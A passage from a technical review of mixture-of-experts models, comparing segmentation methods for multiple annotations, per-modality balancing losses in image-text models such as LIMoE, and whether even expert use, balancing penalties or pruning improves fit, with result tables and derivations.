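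The following results are for lung scans with 16 sampled outlines and annotations from all four radiologists. Energy distance measures how far the predicted set of outlines is from the radiologists' set. Calibration error is the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies for single pixels. Lower is better for both.

| Version | Energy distance | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction compared with every annotation | 0.533 | 0.277% |
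| Transport loss, equal gate weights | 0.282 | 0.215% |
| Transport loss, experts without noise | 0.246 | 0.142% |
| Full method | 0.218 | 0.064% |

Comparing every prediction with every annotation led the model to predict an average outline, another case of fitting the mean. Matching predictions to annotations removed most of this error, and learned gate weights greatly improved calibration. The table does not isolate the effect of the temporary limit.

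Gao and colleagues also ran tests on street scenes in which they randomly relabelled five kinds of object, giving 32 possible labellings of each image. With 35 experts, the average overlap between matched predictions and labellings was 0.761, compared with 0.672 for the best earlier method tested. The calibration error was 0.35 per cent, compared with 2.20 per cent. The energy distance was almost the same, at 0.142 compared with 0.139.

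### Coverage, calibration and cost

No study tests all these methods on the same data, so the table compares what each one adds and what it requires.

| Method | Coverage of modes | Probabilities | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain winner-takes-all | Predictions close to the answers, but some components may never win | None | One output per prediction |
| Relaxed | Frees stuck components but pulls all of them towards the average | None | One setting |
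| Evolving | Frees them without a lasting pull | None without a second stage | A schedule for the number of winners |
| Annealed | Frees them if the starting temperature is high enough | None without scores | A temperature schedule |
| Learned scores | Almost unchanged | One for each prediction | One more output per prediction |
| Information Maximizing Curriculum | High with 50 experts, but experts can ignore data | From a gate trained on the final weights | A weight for every pair of expert and example |
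| Mixture of stochastic experts | High when images have several annotations | From the gate, with low calibration error | A matching problem for every image |

Most of these methods add little computation, because the predictions share most of the network. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the effect on training time was usually negligible. Gao and colleagues' lung-scan model has 41.6 million parameters, while the earlier method whose energy distance at 16 samples (0.264) was closest to theirs has 175 million. A version of their model with 9.4 million parameters scored 0.219, almost as good as the full model.

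The need for data can be a larger drawback. The mixture of stochastic experts learns best when several people have annotated each image. When it was trained with one randomly chosen annotation per scan, its energy distance rose from 0.218 to 0.252 and its calibration error from 0.064 to 0.105 per cent. It could still learn several kinds of outline, because similar scans had different annotations.

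## What changes when the inputs are of several kinds, such as images and text?

Experts can be used evenly overall even when very few of them process one of the data types. Images usually produce far more tokens than text, so a gate can spread the image tokens evenly, send all the text to one expert and still keep an ordinary balancing penalty low. The main remedy is to compute the penalty separately for each data type. This greatly improved accuracy in the model that introduced it, where overfull experts were dropping text tokens. In later studies, more even use has brought little or no measurable gain in accuracy.

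### How a pooled penalty hides the problem

Suppose a layer has ten experts, and a batch contains 90 image tokens and 10 text tokens. If the gate sends all the text to one expert and divides the images equally among the other nine, every expert gets ten tokens. A penalty computed over the whole batch then has the value it takes when experts are used evenly, even though only one expert handles text.

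*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in LIMoE, a Google model that learns to match images with their captions. A single network processes both. Most versions have 32 experts in each sparse layer, and each token uses one of them. The data contained 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens. In the standard setup, the importance loss could come within 0.5 per cent of its minimum even when the layer dropped every text token.

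Each image produced 196 tokens and each caption 16, so text made up 7.5 per cent of the total. If the image tokens are spread evenly over 32 experts and all the text tokens go to one of them, the importance loss is only 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 31. Yet that expert receives more than three times an equal share of the tokens, which can exceed its capacity.

### The local and global entropy terms

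Mustafa and colleagues added two terms for each data type $m$. If the batch has $N_m$ tokens of that type and their average gate weights are $\bar p^{(m)}$, the terms are

$$L_{\text{local}}^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{t\in m}H\big(p(x_t)\big),\qquad L_{\text{global}}^{(m)}=-H\big(\bar p^{(m)}\big).$$

The local and global terms are the earlier $H_s$ and $-H_u$, computed within one data type and with natural logarithms. Lowering the local term makes the gate concentrate each token's probability on fewer experts, and lowering the global term spreads the tokens over more experts. Their sum, $H_s-H_u$, is the negative of the mutual information between the token and the choice of expert, given the data type.

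Text may not need every expert, so LIMoE uses the global term only below a threshold:

$$\max\big(0,\;\tau-H(\bar p^{(m)})\big),\qquad \tau=\ln S.$$

The penalty disappears once the entropy reaches that of $S$ evenly used experts. In most of the ablations, $S$ was 9 for text and 20 for images.

### What each term did

With only the ordinary balancing losses, the gate kept changing which experts it sent text to, and the layers dropped many text tokens. Adding the local term for text made the gate's choices confident but sent all the text to one expert, so the layers dropped even more tokens. Adding the global term spread the text over several experts, which then processed nearly all of it.

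Mustafa and colleagues also trained models with more than a hundred combinations of losses. They tested the models on classifying ImageNet photographs by matching them to text descriptions of the classes, without further training. For each loss term, the table gives the best accuracy among the combinations that include it and the best among those that don't.

| Entropy term | Best accuracy without it | Best accuracy with it |
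|---|---|---|
| Local, text | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Global, text | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| Local, images | 56.2% | 53.5% |
| Global, images | 56.0% | 56.2% |

Both terms helped with text. The global term made little difference for images, because image tokens usually exceeded the threshold without it. The local term was harmful for images, and the paper does not explain why.

The number of experts that text used closely followed the threshold, but accuracy did not rise steadily as the threshold increased. With $S=1$, which switches the global text term off, accuracy was about 54 per cent. With $S$ at 2.5 or 4, training was unstable and accuracy ranged from 17 to 56 per cent. With $S$ from 9 to 32, accuracy was between 56 and 58 per cent. Text evidently needed enough experts for stable training, but adding more improved accuracy little.

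Unequal token counts only partly explain why the terms help. Mustafa and colleagues varied the size of the image patches, which changes the number of image tokens but not the content of the images.

| Image tokens per 16 text tokens | Accuracy, ordinary losses | Accuracy, entropy terms |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24.8% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 26.8% | 40.7% |
| 49 | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| 196 | 17.5% | 57.2% |
| 324 | 40.8% | 58.1% |

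The entropy terms raised accuracy by 14 points even with equal numbers of image and text tokens. An ordinary penalty would already be large if one expert received half of all tokens, so the entropy terms probably helped in another way, perhaps by making routing steadier. The results with ordinary losses vary irregularly, as one would expect from unstable training, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain.

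Two other results show that the entropy terms are neither sufficient nor always necessary for high accuracy. LIMoE also fills each expert with the tokens that have the highest gate weights. Taking tokens in random order instead lowered accuracy from 56.9 to 37.6 per cent, even with the entropy terms. A model with 5 experts reserved for text and 27 for images reached 56.8 per cent without the entropy terms. Reserving experts is simpler, but Mustafa and colleagues consider it harder to extend to many data types and tasks.

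### Balance that depends on the mix of inputs

A pooled penalty can also leave a model balanced for only one ratio of images to text. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, describe how this happens. Let $q^I$ and $q^T$ be the experts' shares of the image tokens and of the text tokens, $a$ the fraction of all tokens that come from images, and $u$ an equal share for every expert. If the total load is even when $a=a_0$, then at any other fraction

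$$q(a)-u=(a-a_0)\,(q^I-q^T).$$

Suppose images use only experts 1 and 2, and text uses only experts 3 and 4. With equal numbers of image and text tokens, each expert has 25 per cent of the load. If images rise to 80 per cent of the tokens, the loads become 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent, and the coefficient of variation rises from 0 to 0.6.

Wu and colleagues observed this in Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model for images and text, after splitting its feed-forward blocks into four experts. They fine-tuned the modified model with a pooled Switch loss, then gave it the same requests at five image resolutions. As the share of image tokens rose from 49 to 89 per cent, the coefficient of variation rose from 0.07 to 0.35, close to the formula's predictions. The formula assumes that $q^I$ and $q^T$ stay fixed, which is not always true. In a second model, cutting each image into twelve tiles changed the routing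 as well as the token count, and the coefficient was 0.09 instead of the predicted 0.31.

Their remedy is a separate Switch loss for each data type, weighted by that type's share of the tokens. The image loss first averages the routing within each image, so that large images do not dominate. The table gives the coefficient of variation, averaged over the layers.

| Balancing loss | Images | Text | All tokens |
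|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all tokens | 0.447 | 0.445 | 0.273 |
| Pooled, with every image counted equally | 0.170 | 0.640 | 0.097 |
| Separate for images and text | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.077 |

In the second row, the overall figure looks good even though text is routed more unevenly there than in the other two cases. In a related test, a LIMoE-style loss improved overall balance only slightly, but its threshold for text was only two of the four experts, so it did not require text to use all four evenly.

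Separate losses barely changed accuracy. Across four models, the average score on six benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the score with a pooled loss. Two of the four models scored highest with no balancing penalty. The main benefit of separate losses is therefore likely to be speed when experts are on different chips, but Wu and colleagues estimated this speedup and did not measure it.

Other methods control routing by data type more directly. Wu and colleagues describe MoMa, which gives each type its own experts, and SMAR, which limits how far the routing of images and text can diverge. Youtu-VL 2.0 balances text and images separately, with quantile biases for each.

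Large models do not always confine one type to a few experts. On 64 requests, Wu and colleagues found that the released Qwen3-VL-30B model used an effective 76 of its 128 experts for images and 61 for text. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu model that handles text, images, video and audio with one gate and no type-specific routing rules. Some experts still specialised by data type. Text was spread more evenly than the other types, unlike in LIMoE, where text was the type at risk. The report does not compare this design with per-type balancing, so it shows only that specialisation can arise without such balancing.

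### Narrowing expert use after training

Choi and Kwak (2026), in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, reuse both entropy terms in a model called S3, which classifies short videos by sentiment, humour or sarcasm. It has a separate mixture for each data type, here video images and text, so an imbalance in one cannot cancel an imbalance in the other. The method has three stages:

1. Train the experts to represent the data, with the importance, load, local and global losses.
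2. Freeze the experts and train only the gates, using the class labels and no balancing losses.
3. Remove the token–expert pairs with the lowest gate weights when the model is used.

The table gives accuracy with 64 experts in each sparse layer, averaged over three runs.

| Data set | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 77.5% |
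| MOSI (sentiment) | 63.6% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 65.2% |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 63.6% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| MUStARD (sarcasm) | 58.7% | 61.6% | 62.6% | 61.6% |

In the second stage, the gates used a narrower set of experts, and accuracy rose on three of the four data sets. The labels could explain that rise, since only the second stage uses them. The third column gives the best result from nine pruning levels for each data set, which favours the method. Choi and Kwak do not test the model without the entropy terms, so the results do not show whether those terms were needed.

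Uneven weights can also be appropriate for individual examples. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes MiSTER-E, which sets the weights of its speech, text and combined experts separately for each example, so one source can dominate when combining sources adds little.

### More experts in use, but no clear gain in accuracy

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether wider expert use improves emotion recognition. They used 4,936 utterances labelled as angry, sad, neutral or excited from IEMOCAP, a collection of recorded conversations. The inputs were the words, the sound of the voice, and motion capture of the face, head and hands. The models were trained on 3,838 utterances and tested on speakers who were not in the training data.

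Both models had seven experts, a dense softmax gate and no balancing penalty. The first gave each data type a single learned weight and added the three representations. The second applied cross-attention first, so that the representation of each type could draw on the other two. The result went to both the gate and the experts.

| Measure | Without cross-attention | With cross-attention | Runs of each | p-value |
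|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per input (0 to 1) | 0.241 ± 0.076 | 0.537 ± 0.145 | 3 | 0.035 |
| Effective experts per input | 1.88 ± 0.35 | 3.25 ± 0.76 | 3 | 0.046 |
| Accuracy | 66.51% ± 4.98 | 67.79% ± 4.33 | 6 | 0.646 |
| Range of accuracy | 58.20–71.58% | 59.29–70.86% | 6 | – |

Cross-attention increased the number of experts in use, but the accuracy difference of 1.28 points could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −4.7 to +7.3 points). The variation between runs did not differ significantly either (p = 0.768). The p-values come from two-sided t-tests.

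The interval rules out a gain of much more than seven points, but a gain of two or three is still possible and would matter on this task. With this much variation, it would take about 85 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of two points. A paired test might have needed fewer, because both models used the same six random seeds and one seed gave poor results in both. The study therefore supports the claim that expert use can rise without a large gain in accuracy, but it does not show that wider use has no benefit.

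The expert counts are also ambiguous. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz average the exponential of the entropy over single inputs, so a low value can mean either dedicated experts or collapse. A rise from 1.88 to 3.25 could therefore mean that the gate had become less decisive, which LIMoE's local term penalises. Other measurements do point to under-utilisation. In the most concentrated run, one of two experts had the highest weight on 99.1 per cent of test inputs, and three experts never had it. With cross-attention, the inputs were spread more evenly over the experts. The most concentrated run was also the most accurate, at 71.58 per cent, but this comparison covers only three runs.

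Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts did not learn complementary functions, and that spreading so little data over more experts fragments the training signal. They did not compare the experts' outputs, so this remains a conjecture. Cross-attention also added parameters and changed the experts' inputs, so overfitting could have offset any benefit from using more of the experts. Adding a balancing penalty to the first model would have changed expert use without changing the inputs. Concentrating use on a few experts was also less risky for the emotion models than for LIMoE, because a dense gate has no capacity limit and drops no inputs.

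## Does more even use of experts give a better fit?

More even use improves the fit only if the busy experts are too few for the task and training can make the idle ones useful. In an experiment on artificial data with a known number of clusters, a mild balancing penalty did not change how often training succeeded, and strong penalties made most runs fail. The initial number of experts mattered more. Training was more likely to find every cluster when it started with surplus experts, and an unpenalised model could discard them afterwards.

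### Lost capacity or useful pruning?

The case for even use, as Teng and colleagues argue, is that an underused expert gets too little gradient to learn, so part of the model's capacity is wasted. Results from Shazeer and colleagues fit this account, since their unbalanced language model with 256 experts predicted no better than a balanced one with 32.

Nowlan and Hinton took the opposite view in 1991. They trained mixtures of 10 or 20 experts to recognise ten vowels from two resonant frequencies of the voice, and compared them with single networks. Some versions of the models also received the speaker's group (man, woman or child), the range of the speaker's frequencies, or both. The table gives the error rates in percent.

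| Extra information | Mixture, training | Mixture, new speakers | Single network, training | Single network, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Group | 13.0 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Range | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Group and range | 5.6 | 6.2 | 13.1 | 16.1 |

The single networks did worse on their training data than the mixtures did on new speakers, so overfitting cannot explain most of the gap between them. But the mixtures' errors rose less from training data to new speakers, by 0.5 to 1.2 points compared with 1.5 to 3.0 for the single networks. Nowlan and Hinton attribute part of this better generalisation to pruning, because many experts ended with negligible weight.

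Their experiments do not isolate that effect. One mixture began with almost 3,600 parameters, while the single network it was compared with had slightly more than 1,200. The mixture would still have been larger after losing half of its parameters. The mixtures also sent the extra information only to the gate, whereas the single networks processed all the inputs together. A mixture that had to use every expert, or one that started with fewer, would have been a better comparison.

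Later tests on real data have not settled whether more even use of experts gives a better fit. On CIFAR-100, a balancing penalty increased the error with one kind of gate but not with another. In emotion recognition, using more of the experts brought no detectable gain. No one knows how many experts these tasks need, so it is hard to tell whether an unused expert was unnecessary or could have improved the fit.

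### Why start with more experts than clusters?

Candocia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by generating data from a known number of clusters, $m$. Each example comes from cluster $\ell$ with probability $\pi^*_\ell$. Its input $x$ follows a bell curve around the cluster's centre, and its target is a linear function of $x$, specific to that cluster, plus noise. By Bayes's rule, the model that fits such data has a softmax gate with scores

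$$s_i(x)=\langle x,\mu_i\rangle+\log\pi_i-\tfrac12\|\mu_i\|^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of expert $i$'s region. The mixing weight $\pi_i$ therefore acts as a bias that training can adjust.

Candocia and colleagues proved that about $m\log m$ experts are enough for $m$ equally common clusters. Training starts with centres drawn at random from the data and reaches almost any chosen accuracy in polynomially many steps. The proof assumes unlimited data, widely separated clusters, and experts that start from a least-squares fit to nearby examples. In their experiments, experts with random starting weights succeeded almost as often.

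*Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* proves that the same order of surplus is also enough for plain Gaussian mixtures. *Guided by the Experts* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2025) proves the same for nonlinear experts trained on the squared error of a blended prediction.

The logarithm comes from the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every kind of coupon. Here each expert's starting centre is a draw and each cluster is a kind of coupon. All $n$ centres miss a given cluster with probability $(1-1/m)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n/m}$. The chance that they miss at least one of the $m$ clusters is therefore at most

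$$m\,e^{-n/m},$$

and this is below $\delta$ when $n\ge m\ln(m/\delta)$.

With six clusters and six experts, the chance that every cluster gets a centre is only 1.5 per cent. It rises to 70 per cent with 16 experts and 97 per cent with 29. If a cluster supplies only 1 per cent of the data, it takes about 300 experts to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one starts there.

Candocia and colleagues then trained mixtures with 2 to 100 experts on data with 2 to 50 clusters. Success rose sharply along the curve $n=m\log m$ and was low for larger problems when the number of experts was close to the number of clusters. Surplus experts can therefore help at the start of training even if the finished model does not need them.

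### What a balancing penalty did

For their balancing experiment, Candocia and colleagues fitted 16 experts to 10,000 examples from six clusters. The closest centres were eight standard deviations apart. They added a penalty to the loss, $\lambda$ times the divergence of the average gate weights from uniform use, where the strength $\lambda$ was between 0 and 1. A run succeeded if the fitted distribution came within 0.02 nats of the true one on new data.

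The experiments used equally common clusters and a skewed mix, with 20 runs for each setting. If each cluster has one expert, the effective number of experts should be 6 for the equal mix and 3.79 for the skewed one.

| Penalty strength | Effective number, equal mix | Effective number, skewed mix | Success, equal mix | Success, skewed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.09 | 3.82 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 | 100% | 85% |
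| 0.4 to 1 | higher | higher | 25–45% | 25–45% |

Without a penalty, the gate used almost exactly the right effective number of experts. A mild penalty spread the weight over more experts without changing the success rate, and strong penalties made most runs fail. The smallest cluster in the skewed mix supplies only one example in a million, so the mix has five clusters in practice and does not test rare clusters.

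The unpenalised runs also show that experts can move to clusters that no centre covered at first. With 16 random centres, about six of the 20 runs on the equal mix should have started with an uncovered cluster, yet all 20 succeeded. Such moves are harder across wider gaps. In a separate test with eight experts, training succeeded less often when the centres were 12 standard deviations apart than when they were 2 apart.

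Candocia and colleagues then pruned the trained models. They kept the experts with the largest mixing weights, rescaled those weights to sum to one, and did not retrain. Unpenalised models needed only about six experts to reach their lowest error, whereas strongly balanced ones needed nearly all 16. A balancing penalty makes each expert contribute to the output, so it can leave a model dependent on experts it would not otherwise need.

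### When is even use the right target?

Suppose the clusters are far apart and $n_\ell$ of the $n$ experts serve only cluster $\ell$. Together those experts receive a share $\pi^*_\ell$ of the inputs, so the most even division gives each of them $\pi^*_\ell/n_\ell$. The divergence from uniform use is then

$$D=\sum_\ell\pi^*_\ell\ln\frac{\pi^*_\ell}{n_\ell/n}.$$

It is zero only if each cluster's share of the experts equals its share of the data. So if each cluster has one expert, even use is the right target only when the clusters are equally common.

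If two clusters supply 80 and 20 per cent of the data and each has its own expert, even use would send the small cluster's expert another 30 per cent of the data from the large cluster. Most of that expert's inputs would then come from the wrong cluster, and a single linear expert could not fit both clusters.

When there are more experts than clusters, using the experts evenly forces several of them to share a cluster. This need not harm predictions, because the experts that share a cluster can be copies of each other. However, each copy learns from fewer examples, and the surplus experts are harder to find and remove.

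The formula also suggests why the strong penalties failed. In the equal mix, 16 experts can fit the data exactly with three experts on each of four clusters and two on each of the others, which gives a divergence of only 0.017. In the skewed mix, groups of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 experts give 0.003. At a strength of 0.4, the best penalised solution for the equal mix must therefore be within 0.4 × 0.017, or 0.007 nats, of the truth, given enough data. This is well inside the threshold for success, so accurate and nearly even solutions existed, but most runs did not find one in 10,000 updates.

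A possible reason is that a balancing penalty keeps all the components in use when there are several per cluster, and such mixtures converge slowly in the final stage of fitting. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* introduces gradient methods that avoid this slowdown. Repeating the experiment with such a method, or with more updates, would test this explanation.

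Equal weights can do more harm if they are fixed in advance. If five of 16 centres land in one of six equal clusters, fixed weights of 1/16 give that cluster 31 per cent of the probability instead of 17 per cent. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* therefore lets the weights change during training.

Bayesian statistics has a similar trade-off. Rousseau and Mengersen's *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models* studies plain mixtures with too many components and a prior on the weights proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\alpha-1}$. An $\alpha$ above 1 favours even weights. As the data grow, surplus components lose their weight if $\alpha<d/2$ and become duplicates of true components if $\alpha>d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in each component.

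The threshold comes from comparing two ways to fit the data with one component too many. With $N$ examples, the model can give the extra component a weight below about $N^{-1/2}$, which has a prior probability of order $N^{-\alpha/2}$. Or it can bring all $d$ of the extra component's parameters within about $N^{-1/4}$ of another component's, which has a prior probability of order $N^{-d/4}$. The model is more likely to empty the extra component when $\alpha/2<d/4$. Rousseau and Mengersen recommend a small $\alpha$, because the other components are easier to interpret when the extra ones are empty. A balancing penalty pushes towards even use and is added to the average loss per example, so its total effect grows with the amount of data, unlike the prior's.

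Uniform targets cause similar trouble in other kinds of learning. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that several methods for learning from unlabelled images implicitly favour clusters of equal size. This works well when the classes are balanced, as in ImageNet, but can make results worse when some classes are much more common than others. A target with a few large clusters and many small ones gave better results on such data. If the skew is known, a mixture's balancing target could also be set to match it.

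### Why language models may differ

The experiment by Candocia and colleagues suits free weights unusually well. The clusters are distinct, linear experts can fit them exactly, and there are more experts than clusters. The gate is also dense, so a little-used expert can still change during training, unlike one that a top-k router never selects. In language, the number of clusters is unknown. If text contains more useful distinctions than the model has experts, an idle expert could have learned one of them.

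Idle experts also take up memory, because every expert must stay in memory whether or not the router selects it. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) report in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* that 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in the language model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B belong to experts. Removing half of the experts would cut the model from about 240 to 125 gigabytes.

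Uneven use also slows hardware, but balancing the router is not the only remedy. In *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2026) ran the open model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, with its experts spread over eight chips. In the most uneven layers, one expert received up to 20 per cent of the load and one chip received 30 to 35 per cent. Equal shares would be about 3 per cent for each expert and 12.5 per cent for each chip.

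They regard mild imbalance as a natural result of specialisation, since mathematics problems should mainly use the experts that are good at mathematics. Their method sends excess tokens, along with the expert weights needed to process them, to less busy chips without changing the model's output. It made gpt-oss-120b about 1.9 times as fast, and sped up a single layer by up to five times under extreme imbalance. Li points out that an ordinary balancing penalty serves both learning and hardware efficiency. Moving work between chips allows the two aims to be handled separately.

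### Telling starvation from harmless surplus

A rarely used expert may still matter to a model's performance. Tseng and colleagues removed 10 to 50 per cent of the experts from three language models and compared five ways of choosing which to remove. Removing the least-used experts gave the worst result in 43 of 54 tests.

Some rarely used experts have large effects. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines "super experts", which produce rare but extreme outputs that a model depends on. In a Qwen model, these experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times an equal share of tokens. Pruning experts by how often they were used removed all of them. Whether a model survived pruning depended on keeping a few such experts.

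Average gate weights can also be uninformative. In the model of Liao and Kyrillidis, each expert has its own sigmoid gate, so the weights do not have to add up to one. Every expert has an average weight of one half on their data, whether or not it has learned anything useful.

A removal test measures an expert's contribution directly by disabling the expert, letting the gate choose from the others, and comparing the loss on held-out data with and without it. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) uses such a test while adding experts early in training, and discards the newest expert if disabling it does not raise the loss. Liao and Kyrillidis proved that repeated removal can identify the surplus experts exactly in their model. At each step they remove the expert whose absence gives the lowest error, and they stop when no further removal helps. Only the experts that match the true ones remain,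 and further training brings them to the exact solution.

Testing experts one at a time can give the wrong answer for a group. If two experts are copies, the model may lose either one safely but not both. Experts that work together cause a related problem, so Tseng and colleagues add a score for each pair that the router selects for the same token:

$$F_{ij}=\operatorname{mean}\big(g_i\,g_j\,\|E_i\|\,\|E_j\|\big)$$

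Here $g_i$ is expert $i$'s gate weight and $\|E_i\|$ is the size of its output. A high value means that removing both experts would take away a large joint contribution. With half of the experts removed, this method had an average rank of 1.58 out of five, compared with 2.42 for the next best, which scores each expert separately.

A removal test cannot detect starvation because it shows only whether the current model depends on an expert, not whether sending that expert more inputs would reduce the error. In the earlier $y=|x|$ example, one poor solution sends no inputs to an expert that outputs $-x$. Removing that expert changes nothing, but sending it the negative inputs would halve the error.

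To find out whether a better model could use it, one can restart the expert where the fit is poor. *Extreme deconvolution* (2009) describes such a procedure for Gaussian mixtures:

1. Merge two components that account for the same data points, and split a third in two.
2. Train these three components while holding the others fixed, then train the whole mixture.
3. Keep the change only if the total likelihood has risen.

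This would solve the earlier example with targets near 0, 10 and 100, where one component sits near 5 and two sit near 100. Merging the two near 100 frees a component, which the mixture needs in order to split the one near 5 and give each group its own component.

The choice of components to move also matters. The usual merge score multiplies two components' responsibilities for each data point and adds the results. *Filling the gaps* (2016) points out that this score is close to zero for nearly empty components, so it overlooks the best candidates for reuse. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) instead selects low-weight components at random for reactivation, with a probability that rises as their weight falls and is 75 per cent at a quarter of the reference weight. This rule can rescue starved components, but it will also disturb harmless surplus ones because it depends only on weight.

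A fair restart test also requires training an unchanged copy of the model for the same number of steps, since extra training alone may lower the loss. If the restarted model does better than the copy on held-out data, the idle expert was starved. If several restarts in different places bring no improvement, the expert is probably surplus for that task and amount of data.
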